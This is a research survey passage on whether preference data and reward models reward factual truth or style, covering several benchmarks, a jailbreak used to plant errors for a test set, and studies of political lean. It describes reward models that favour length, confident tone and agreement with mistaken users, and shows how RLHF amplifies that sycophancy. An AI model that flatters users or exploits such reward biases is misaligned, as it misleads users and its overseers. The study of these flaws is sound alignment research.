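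To test a constitution, the researchers gave it to GPT-4o and had the model label new pairs. On ordinary human preferences, this worked no better than asking the model to pick the best answer, because GPT-4o already shared most of those preferences. When the researchers reversed every label, a constitution raised the model's agreement with the reversed labels from 27% to 66%. A constitution can therefore contain information about a dataset, but high agreement on ordinary data is weak evidence for any particular rule.

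Unlike an embedding, a written rule can refer to truth directly. But the language model must still identify the true answer to apply the rule correctly. It is also given the label when it proposes rules, so it may generate a rule that justifies a rater's mistake. The method scores each rule separately from the others. "Select the numbered list" matched 73% of relevant choices in one dataset, but some of those lists may have won because they were longer or more complete. Findeis and colleagues say that their method does not show causes and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well.

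Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking ten features from their own method and ten principles from the other for each dataset. After controlling for length, 43 of the 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broader and did not capture Arena users' dislike of refusals. Neither method measures truth independently of a language model.

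### Adding a fact-check

The closest published attempt to add one concerns citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from chatbots that search the web. For around 800 conversations, a language model compared each claim with the page cited for it. In a model of the votes, the number of claims supported by the cited page had a coefficient of 0.285, and the number of claims with an irrelevant citation had a coefficient of 0.273. Users seem to have rewarded citations almost equally whether or not they supported the claim. Zhao and colleagues found that the researchers who voted in SciArena preferred citations that supported the claim, perhaps because they knew the literature.

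Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational, and citations may be a proxy for some other quality, such as thoroughness. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reports that, in the same dataset, the number of citations no longer had a significant effect when both answers cited news.

A developer who wants to know how far a dataset rewards truth could combine these methods as follows:

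1. Draw a random sample of pairs whose answers make factual claims.
2. Have people who cannot see the raters' choices check the main claims against sources. Record which answer has fewer false claims, and record omissions separately.
3. Measure length and layout with a program. Have a language model label tone, values and agreement with the user, one quality at a time.
4. Count the pairs in which the more accurate answer has the less popular style. If there are few, check more pairs to find others, because only these pairs can separate truth from style.
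5. Fit the regression without the fact-check, then with it, and compare the coefficients.

At the rate Niwa and colleagues paid, checking the main claims in 1,000 pairs would cost about $43,000. If the answers differed in accuracy in 200 of those pairs, the estimated effect of truth would have a margin of error of at least 7 points. That is precise enough to detect an effect as large as the one for severe errors in Arena, but not one of 6 points.

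| Result | Likely meaning | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Truth has a positive coefficient that hardly changes when style is added | Raters favoured true answers for something other than the measured style | Whether they recognised the errors or liked an unmeasured quality, such as precise detail |
| Truth has a positive coefficient that disappears when style is added | True answers won because they were better presented | Whether raters would have minded the errors if they had noticed them |
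| Truth has no effect with or without style | Choices did not follow the facts | Whether raters missed the errors or accepted them |
| Truth has a negative coefficient | Raters favoured false answers | Whether they shared a false belief or liked something that accompanies falsehood |
| Truth matters when a language model judges it but not when people check it | Raters and the model probably found the same false claims plausible | Whether either was reacting to tone |
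| The coefficient on confidence shrinks when the fact-check is added | Confidence had been standing in for truth | Whether the remainder is taste or errors in the check |

The weight labelers put on agreement with the user (g) needs to be estimated separately from the weight they put on truth (t). When a user states a factual belief and one answer accepts it while the other rejects it, the log-odds that labelers prefer the agreeing answer are g + t if the user is right, because that answer is also true, and g − t if the user is wrong. Separating the weights requires both kinds of pairs. For example, if labelers prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time when users are right and 45% when they are wrong, the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.20, so g is about 0.59 and t about 0.79.

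This calculation assumes both weights are the same in the two groups. When raters wrote the prompts, g also includes their sincere mistakes. A developer could have people who know the facts judge the same pairs. If g falls, part of what looked like a taste for agreement probably came from the original raters' false beliefs.

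## Testing whether a reward model follows facts or style

A regression on existing labels can only use the pairs that developers happened to collect. After training a reward model on those labels, developers can write whatever pairs they need and compare the model's scores. This tests what the model learned, which may differ from what the raters meant.

### Building a controlled pair

The original smallpox answers would make a poor test, because they differ in date, tone and praise at once. A *controlled pair* consists of two answers that differ in one respect only. Writing each smallpox answer with both dates gives four answers and three useful comparisons:

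- Warm with 1980 against warm with 1977 tests whether the model rewards the right date.
- Warm with 1980 against blunt with 1980 tests taste, because both answers are true.
- Blunt with 1980 against warm with 1977 tests whether truth or taste has more influence on the score. This pair is not controlled, but the other two make it possible to interpret.

Changing only a date is easy, but most edits to an answer also change something else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, among other changes. In their example, a sentence about the benefits of exercise gains jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. These additions are new factual claims, so a reward model might score the longer answer higher for its information rather than its length. Rewriting can also leave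 its own traces in the text. To control for these, the researchers had the language model rewrite the altered answer again to remove the added feature, then compared the two rewritten versions.

A test pair can also mislead when different models wrote its two answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models rank text by their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models, relative to the others, and correlated this with the scores of five reward models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. If a strong model writes all the true answers and a weak one writes the false ones, a reward model could therefore do well partly by detecting which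 model wrote each answer.

### Nine comparisons

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoids the authorship problem by having GPT-4o write nearly all the answers. For general questions, GPT-4o first gave a correct answer. The researchers then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to make it insert factual errors into a copy. People checked that the first answer was right and the second was wrong. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one correct and one incorrect. A fourth group tests safety, where the better answer is a refusal if the question is dangerous and a helpful reply if it only sounds dangerous.

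Each answer comes in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type). Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three incorrect ones gives nine comparisons per question. In the three *easy* comparisons, the correct answer is longer or has more formatting. In the three *normal* ones, the styles match, and in the three *hard* ones, the incorrect answer is longer or has more formatting.

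Suppose a reward model scores answers only by length, at one point per 100 words. The smallpox answers have 20, 120 and 140 words in the three styles, whichever date they give. The table shows whether the model picks the true answer.

| | False, short | False, long | False, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True, short** | Tie | No | No |
| **True, long** | Yes | Tie | No |
| **True, Markdown** | Yes | Yes | Tie |

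If a coin toss settles ties, the model scores 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. Its average is 50%, the same as for a model that guesses every time, so the average alone can't distinguish the two.

If the reward model also gives half a point for the right date, its normal score rises to 100%, but its hard score rises only to 33%. Half a point outweighs the 20 extra words in the Markdown version, but not the 100 or more extra words in a long answer compared with a short one. A model can therefore detect every error and still get a low hard score because it gives errors too little weight, so the normal score is the better test of whether it detects them.

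Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The table compares three of them with the two invented ones.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only (invented) | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Length and truth (invented) | 100% | 100% | 33% | 78% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
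| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

Skywork's model had the highest average score but did worse than chance on hard comparisons, where the incorrect answer had the fuller style. SOLAR did best on those comparisons, so it probably favoured short, plain answers. A developer who chose a reward model by hard score alone would have picked SOLAR over the other two, even though it was worse at telling correct from incorrect answers in the same style. The gap between the easy and hard scores shows whether a model favours the fuller style or the plainer one.

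These averages cover much more than facts, because the four subject areas count equally and only general chat, with 129 questions, tests factual statements directly. Skywork's model scored 95.7% on safety and 69.5% on chat. The chat pairs are also imperfectly controlled for length. False answers average 406 tokens against 351 for correct ones in plain text, and 489 against 423 in Markdown, so even the normal comparisons put a model that scores longer answers higher at a disadvantage.

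In one of the paper's examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score to 4.66. RM-Bench counts the comparison between the correct sentence and the first false version as a success, because accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

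NVIDIA built Nemotron's reward model to rate correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness scores were clearly higher for the better answers only on safety questions. In mathematics and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

Reward models have improved a good deal since then. The Qwen team's 87.1% average in 2026 implies a hard score of at least 61%, even if the easy and normal scores were perfect. The 2024 leader's hard score was 46.6%.

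### Errors that nobody planted

False statements that a model writes on request may be easier to spot than ones it makes by accident, and the factuality part of RewardBench 2 contains both. Malik and colleagues took questions that people had asked chatbots and collected answers from nine language models, some answering normally and others instructed to include subtle errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. The researchers then grouped one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate, and dropped the roughly 30% of groups on which Claude disagreed with GPT-4o.

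A reward model has to score the accurate answer highest of the four, so guessing gives 25%. Malik and colleagues tried building the test in different ways, and reward models did worst when all the false answers came from models that had answered normally. The researchers infer that reward models are good at recognising deliberate errors. This seems plausible, because an accidental error is a statement to which the language model assigned a high probability, and a reward model built from a similar language model may do the same. Labelling errors could also lower the scores. If GPT-4o and Claude misjudge accidental errors more often, some choices marked wrong will actually be right.

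The finding suggests that RM-Bench's chat scores are too high, since all of its false chat answers contain planted errors, which are easier to detect than accidental ones. The final factuality set has slightly more planted errors than accidental ones, because a harder set with only accidental errors would have had too few questions.

The best score in the 2025 paper was 87.2%, from a language model that judges answers against written criteria. Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.5%. Nobody checked most of the answers against a source, so these scores measure agreement with two AI judges, which could distort comparisons between training sets. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.4% after training on Tulu, a public collection of preferences, and 62.5% after training on Skywork, another public collection. GPT-4o had chosen the preferred answers in the Tulu data. The model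 trained on Tulu may be better at identifying accurate answers, or it may have learned to match GPT-4o's judgments of accuracy.

A good benchmark score also doesn't guarantee good results in training. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models and measured its average score on a set of standard tests. The average started at 54.1. One reward model, built on the language model itself, scored 67.9 on RewardBench 2 and raised the average to 60.4. Another, built on a different model, scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 but raised the average only to 54.5.

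### Agreement with people and agreement with the facts

Most benchmarks report one accuracy figure, although "accurate" can mean matching human choices or picking correct answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures the two separately with a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. The first part has 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Arena. The second takes questions from five standard tests, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and following precise instructions, and samples 32 answers to each question from the same language model. A program checks which answers are correct, so no rater's taste affects the labels.

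The researchers also tested a rule that always picks the longer answer, much like the invented length-only model.

| Reward model | Agrees with Arena users | Picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins | 59.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% |

A rule that favours longer answers matched people's votes slightly better than a reward model with 340 billion parameters, but it did worse than guessing at identifying correct answers, and on code it was right only 31% of the time. A developer who looked only at the votes would have ranked this rule above two models that were far better at recognising correct answers. When people had chosen the shorter answer, the rule matched their choice 6% of the time, compared with 56% for Athene's model and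 63% for Nemotron's.

Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's agreement with Arena users or its correctness better predicts the results of training. They used nine reward models to train nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B and collected 12,190 votes on the results. Agreement with Arena users predicted these votes better than correctness did, which is unsurprising because the votes also measured what Arena users like. After they adjusted the votes for style, agreement with users became a slightly worse predictor, while correctness predicted as well as before. A developer who cares about truth needs to choose the correctness measure for its own sake, because it will not reliably be the better predictor of votes.

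However, the correctness part checks only final answers, working code and compliance with instructions. The program will still count a multiple-choice answer as correct if it reaches the right option through false statements.

### Taking the errors out

A reverse test removes factual differences and checks whether a reward model can predict taste. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of stories, poems, speeches and other texts. Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automatic filter removed about 15% for serious grammatical mistakes, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the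 lengths were not too different.

Four ordinary reward models picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. Three generative reward models, which reason in writing before they choose, did better:

| Generative reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |

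The 81.8% that the paper's abstract reports for generative models is one model's score in one language. The six scores average about 65%. Two models of the same size that both reason first differ by 25 points in English, so written reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the results. Language models without special training as judges averaged 53.9%, and those that reason at length did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason first, scored 68.7%.

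There are also reasons to be cautious about the 52.7% average. Two of the four ordinary models have identical English scores in all eight genres, which looks like a copying error, though leaving out both sets of scores raises the average only to about 55%. One of the two, AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics, so it would not be expected to judge poetry well. The matching for length must also have been loose, because the lengths of the preferred English texts had a standard deviation of about 1,800, three times that of the rejected ones. A score for the length rule would show whether this matters.

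Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mainly teaches reward models to detect objective errors. Liu and colleagues had concluded almost the opposite, that many reward models are closer to models of style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was evaluated on both groups' benchmarks and on the other two.

| Test | Basis of the correct choice | Score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, same style | Correctness or safety | 74.7% | 50% |
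| RM-Bench, wrong answer in fuller style | Correctness or safety | 46.6% | 50% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | Accuracy, according to two AI judges | 69.9% | 25% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | Correctness, checked by a program | 61% | 50% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | Votes of Arena users | 62.4% | 50% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | Creative quality, according to annotators | 53.1% | 50% |

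"Style" means different things in the two conclusions. In RM-Bench it means length and layout, which a model can measure without understanding the text. In WritingPreferenceBench it means originality, elegance and emotional effect, as judged by annotators. The Skywork model responds strongly to length and layout, moderately to errors, and hardly at all to literary quality. Failing a test of taste is therefore not evidence that a reward model follows the facts. WritingPreferenceBench could not have provided that evidence, because its pairs contain no deliberate errors. To support their conclusion, Ying and colleagues would need to add errors to the same stories and retest the same models.

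A developer cannot simply divide a reward model's score into truth and taste, because much of what remains after truth may reflect length and layout, which are poor substitutes for what readers enjoy. The developer needs at least three sets of answer pairs: one where the answers differ only in truth, one where they differ only in length or layout, and one where both are equally true but people prefer one for its quality.

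### Changing one feature at a time

Features other than length and layout can also raise a score. Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of answers to test length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness, using 100 questions for each feature. Three people judged each pair. Four reward models and three general language models then judged the same pairs.

Across all the features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Reward models did best on lists, disagreeing on about 15% of pairs, because people like lists too. They did worst on jargon and vagueness, disagreeing on more than 50%. A vague answer makes many broad claims and few specific ones. The researchers suggest that such answers may do well in training data because vague statements are hard to prove false. If so, raters' factual corrections could have taught the models to reward vagueness.

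To find the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. They think reward models exaggerate these slight tendencies.

Counting choices can itself produce this exaggeration. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that had exactly learned the raters' 54.4% preference for jargon would add about 0.18 points for it. If two responses differed only in jargon, the reward model would therefore pick the one with jargon 100% of the time. Developers should look at the size of the score gap as well as its direction.

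Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them recent. For school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with two correct ones, of about 171 and 477 words. DeBERTa, an older model, picked the correct answer far more often when it was long. Several of the newer models picked it less often when it was long, apparently because their developers had selected training data to discourage long answers. They sometimes scored the short incorrect answer above the long correct one. A high hard score on RM-Bench could come from the same overcorrection for length, as SOLAR's may have.

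They also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. When the phrase came before the correct answer, the models' accuracy in choosing between correct and incorrect answers fell by an average of 22.6%. A model could then prefer a plain, incorrect "1977" to a hesitant, correct "1980". Models should penalise hesitation when the answer is right, but all five also favoured a direct wrong answer over a hesitant wrong one.

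Another test added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer. A reward model should ideally favour high confidence on questions where it can identify the right answer and low confidence on the others. The correlation between the label a model favoured and its accuracy was 0.35 for the best model and about zero for the worst, so the reward for confident wording had little to do with whether the model could identify the right answer.

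### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Pairs for testing flattery are hard to control, because an answer that agrees with a user usually sounds friendlier than one that corrects them. Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs mostly varied the friendliness. People and reward models each picked the flattering answer about half the time, but they disagreed with each other on about 41% of pairs, not far from the 50% expected if both had chosen at random. The general language models picked the flattering answer in 75% to 85% of pairs.

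Fein and colleagues controlled for tone by changing the user's message and keeping the answers the same. They first found questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggestion from the user, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, to each question and rescored the answers.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
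| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Every model had picked the correct answer before the user made a suggestion, so the first column should be 0% and the second 100%. DeBERTa switched away from the correct answer in 40% of cases even when the user had endorsed it. Its scores seem to change almost at random when the question changes, so much of its 63.3% in the first column may reflect instability rather than a tendency to reward agreement. AllenAI's model almost never switched away from a correct answer that the user supported, so its 58.3% is much clearer evidence that it rewards agreement.

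How much harm such a reward does depends on the later training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(k × r) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the answer's score, and k measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. (It is the inverse of the penalty constant β in the formula for RLHF.) If a model agrees with a mistaken user in a share p of its answers, and agreeing answers all score d points higher than corrections, the share after training is

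p × exp(k × d) / (p × exp(k × d) + 1 − p)

With p at 20%, a one-point lead and k = 1, agreement rises to 40%. Doubling k raises it to 65%. If agreement starts at 1%, it reaches only 2.7% at k = 1, so high initial confidence in the facts gives a language model some protection from a bad reward model.

Comparing average scores can mislead when scores vary within a group. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 5. Agreeing answers average only 0.25, so a test of averages would suggest that the reward model favours corrections. With weak training (k = 0.1), the share of agreeing answers falls from 20% to 19%. With stronger training (k = 1), it rises to 43%, because training favours the few agreeing answers with very high scores. A tester should therefore sample many answers to each question and examine the ones that score highest.

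Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. If raters favour answers that confirm a user's view, the reward model will learn to favour them too. In their experiments, higher rewards for agreement were common and changed the language model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. An agreeing answer may still score higher partly because of its tone. To separate the two, a developer could write a friendly correction ("Many people remember it as 1977, and that was the last natural case, but the declaration came in 1980") and a curt agreement ("Yes, 1977"), then compare their scores. If the friendly correction scores higher, the model had probably been rewarding friendliness more than agreement.

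### Looking inside the model

All these tests use only the text given to the reward model and the score it returns. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce that score. The kind of sparse autoencoder that Movva and colleagues applied to text embeddings also works on activations. As with embeddings, a person or a language model names each feature after reading the texts in which it is strongest, so one feature might be named "factual accuracy".

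A feature named for truth gets its name from the texts somebody read, and those texts may share other traits. They may all contain exact dates, cite sources or sound like an encyclopedia. A feature that responds to exact dates would be equally strong for an answer about smallpox with the date 1980 and one with the date 1977. The name would also be unreliable if whoever chose it had not checked the facts.

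Controlled pairs of answers provide a better test. If a feature tracks truth, it should be stronger in the true answer when only the truth differs, including when the error is accidental, and it should stay the same when only the tone differs. Researchers should also alter the feature inside the model and check whether the score changes, because the model may compute the information without using it in the score. A change in the score shows only that the feature affects it, and researchers could still be wrong about what the feature represents.

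Fein and colleagues started from pairs of answers instead of names. They averaged a reward model's activations for hesitant answers and subtracted the average for direct answers to the same questions, which gave them a direction representing hesitation. When they removed that direction, the models penalised hesitation less. To check that the direction also represented hesitation in other data, they applied the change to RewardBench 2 and looked at the cases where it altered the model's choice. GPT-5.1 rated the newly favoured answers as more hesitant.

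The method failed for agreement with the user, because removing that direction could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without causing other harm, such as less agreement with users who were right. The researchers conclude that the model's internal signals for agreement overlap with useful ones. A feature called "factual accuracy" could also be mixed with agreement, since users are often right and the true answer in much of the training data therefore agrees with them.

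## Whether reward models trained on truth also learn political values

A developer could try to keep raters' politics out of a reward model by training it only on true and false statements instead of preference labels. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained models this way in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, and most of the models still scored left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones.

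Santurkar and colleagues had found that language models moved to the political left after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually aims at helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so it was unclear which aim caused the move. Training on truth alone was a way to test whether truthfulness did.

### The statements and the models

To test reward models for political lean, the researchers first had GPT-3.5 Turbo write a dataset called TwinViews. It contains 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic, and the researchers told GPT-3.5 Turbo to keep their style and length similar. One pair is about whether the law should require paid family leave or let employers decide. A reward model leans left on TwinViews if it gives left-leaning statements a higher average score.

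Three public reward models trained on human preferences (from the RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM projects) all leaned left. The lean increased with model size, but the three models also differed in training data and method.

Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They used no preference data, only pairs of one true and one false statement from one of four datasets:

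- TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw false answers from language models.
- FEVER, which has claims about people, films and other subjects, based on Wikipedia.
- SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions.
- About 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini, such as that orangutans are great apes.

Of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four datasets, 11 leaned left. Larger models usually leaned further left. The 12 results are not independent, because every model came from the same family and was tested on the same political statements.

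The truth-trained models' lean was also slight. In a regression on the scores, the main effect of political side was 0.050 points in favour of the left for these models, compared with 0.516 for the preference-trained ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those leads correspond to picking the left-leaning statement 51% and 63% of the time, respectively. Different reward models use different scales, so the tenfold difference is only a rough guide.

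The lean also varied by topic. The table adds each topic's own effect to the main effect.

| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on truth |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 left | 0.07 left |
| Renewable energy | 0.86 left | 0.11 left |
| Labour unions | 0.67 left | 0.23 left |
| Immigration | 0.35 left | 0.10 left |
| Healthcare | 0.54 left | 0.02 right |
| Death penalty | 0.48 left | 0.15 right |
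| Taxation | 0.13 right | 0.03 right |

On taxation, both kinds of model scored the right-leaning statements higher. The truth-trained models leaned right on five of the 15 topics in the regression, though by about 0.02 points or less on three of them.

### Political content and wording

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the left-leaning results. The first was that the truth datasets contained political content. The researchers searched for political keywords, checked the matches by hand, and found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of the other datasets. SciQ, for example, had 35 questions about climate change. A separate check of 1,000 examples from each dataset with GPT-3.5 also found very little. They removed the political examples they had found before training, so those examples could not have caused the 11 left-leaning results.

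The second explanation was wording. Many false claims in FEVER contain words such as "only", as in "Gabrielle Union has only ever been an author". One right-leaning TwinViews statement uses the same word to restrict marriage to a man and a woman. A reward model that had learned to penalize "only" would give both statements lower scores.

To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier that uses only words and phrases of up to three words. On the machine-written facts, it showed the same political pattern as the Pythia models, so wording is probably the best explanation for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relation to those of the Pythia models, so simple word patterns are an unlikely cause there. But a neural network can also pick up subtler cues, such as a negative or sweeping tone, which a count of short phrases would miss.

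### Four remaining explanations

Fulay and colleagues do not establish what causes the left lean. A language model may already associate truth with certain political positions before it is trained as a reward model. If careful factual writing appears more often beside left-leaning views in the pretraining text, training a model to reward factual statements could also raise the scores it gives those views.

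Pythia's pretraining text contains more left-leaning than right-leaning material, but a general lean inherited from that text is too simple an explanation for the truth-trained models' left lean. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of documents from the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia, and found 4.46% left-leaning and 1.75% right-leaning. Across several models, positions in the training data correlated with the model's own positions at 0.88 on average, but for Pythia the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant. The Pythia model tested in that paper even slightly favoured restrictive migration policy, whereas the truth-trained Pythia models leaned left on immigration.

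There is better evidence that training text can cause a political lean. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes training the same model further on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia with more right-leaning content. The Wikipedia version adopted left-leaning users' positions 13.1 percentage points more often than right-leaning users' positions. For the Grokipedia version, the difference was −1.2 points.

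The closest thing to a replication of the truth experiment examined the activations of language models instead of training reward models. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to separate true from false statements on uncontroversial subjects. They then applied the probes to disputed claims on topics such as climate change and election fraud. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main probe gave claims that liberals usually endorse a median 86% probability of being true. When the researchers told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, the median fell below 50% with the same probe. The probe therefore seems to track partly what the model's current persona would assert. These models had already been through post-training, so the association between truth and liberal claims may not come from pretraining.

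The lean grows with model size, which fits the pretraining explanation, since larger models absorb more from their training text. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a shift towards the libertarian left as models grow. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds the same tendency but warns that models which answer the questions unreliably appear close to neutral. Some of the growth may therefore come from larger models answering more reliably, which makes their lean easier to measure.

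A second explanation is that the TwinViews statements are unevenly matched. In one pair about public transport, the left-leaning statement gives reasons (less congestion and pollution) and the right-leaning one gives none. A reward model that prefers claims with reasons would favour the left-leaning statement here regardless of any political bias. The right-leaning statements may also be less typical of their side. A small language model gave the left-leaning statements an average 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative.

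Other tests give mixed results. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) varied values and style independently and found that reward models preferred secular values and self-expression, so style cannot explain every lean. But Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven reward models, including UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model, on survey questions and found that they best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Elle compared the distribution of a model's scores across the options with the distribution of a group's answers. A model that scores the options almost equally would match groups with mixed opinions, which may be why this result differs so much from a left lean on TwinViews.

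The models may also have learned quirks of the truth datasets, or fine-tuning itself may change political answers. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four language models on political and neutral text and found that scores on a political questionnaire shifted about as often with either kind. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, found that training a model to prefer certain sports teams changed its political answers, usually without a clear move to the left or right. Such changes could make any one model lean left or right, but they do not readily explain why 11 out of 12 leaned left.

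The choice of facts can also slant a dataset politically. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions, all factually defensible, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. Right-leaning answers moved the model right on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice, and left-leaning answers moved it left. Answers meant to be balanced also moved it right. A dataset about films and chemistry is less likely to have such a slant, but a keyword search would not detect a slant if there were one.

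The last explanation is that some political statements rest on claims that evidence can settle. A reward model that gives a low score to a denial of human-caused climate change is scoring it accurately, even if the denial is more common on one side of politics. This could help explain why the preference-trained models leaned furthest left on climate. It explains much less about the truth-trained models, which leaned further left on labour unions than on climate and leaned right on the death penalty, a largely moral question.

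Each explanation predicts a different experimental result.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining links truth with certain positions | Pretrain matched models on text with different political balances, then use the same truth data | The lean follows the pretraining text |
| The political statements are unequal | Have supporters of each position write its best version, with equal reasons and detail | The lean shrinks |
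| The models learned quirks of the truth data | Rewrite true and false statements to match in wording and tone | The lean disappears |
| Some statements rest on checkable claims | Sort the claims by whether evidence can settle them, then fact-check those it can | The lean appears only where one side's claim is false |

An easier control would be to swap the true and false labels and train again. If the political lean depends on what the reward model learned from the labels, whether truth or wording, it should reverse. If the lean stays the same, the reward model probably had it from the start.

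### What a reward model inherits

A reward model usually starts as a language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it keeps some of that model's preferences. They tested ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma with 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing instead. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer, so the researchers didn't have to choose which answers to test.

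Psychologists have compiled lists of words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion, such as "love" and "family". Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Even so, the ten highest-scoring answers for Llama-based models included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The averages for Gemma-based models were five and zero.

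The same difference appeared in the original language models, before any reward training. To compare two of them, the researchers gave each token the score

½ × (p + q) × log(q / p)

where p is the probability that Gemma gives the token as an answer and q is the probability that Llama gives it. If Gemma answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 60%, the score is 0.35 × log 6, or about 0.63. The first factor keeps out tokens that neither model would ever use, which can otherwise have huge ratios. In the actual comparison of two small models, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

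Christian and colleagues then trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical preference data with identical settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two families narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped closing. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs largely removed it. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both families after 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method is designed to preserve the original model's language ability and may preserve its preferences too.

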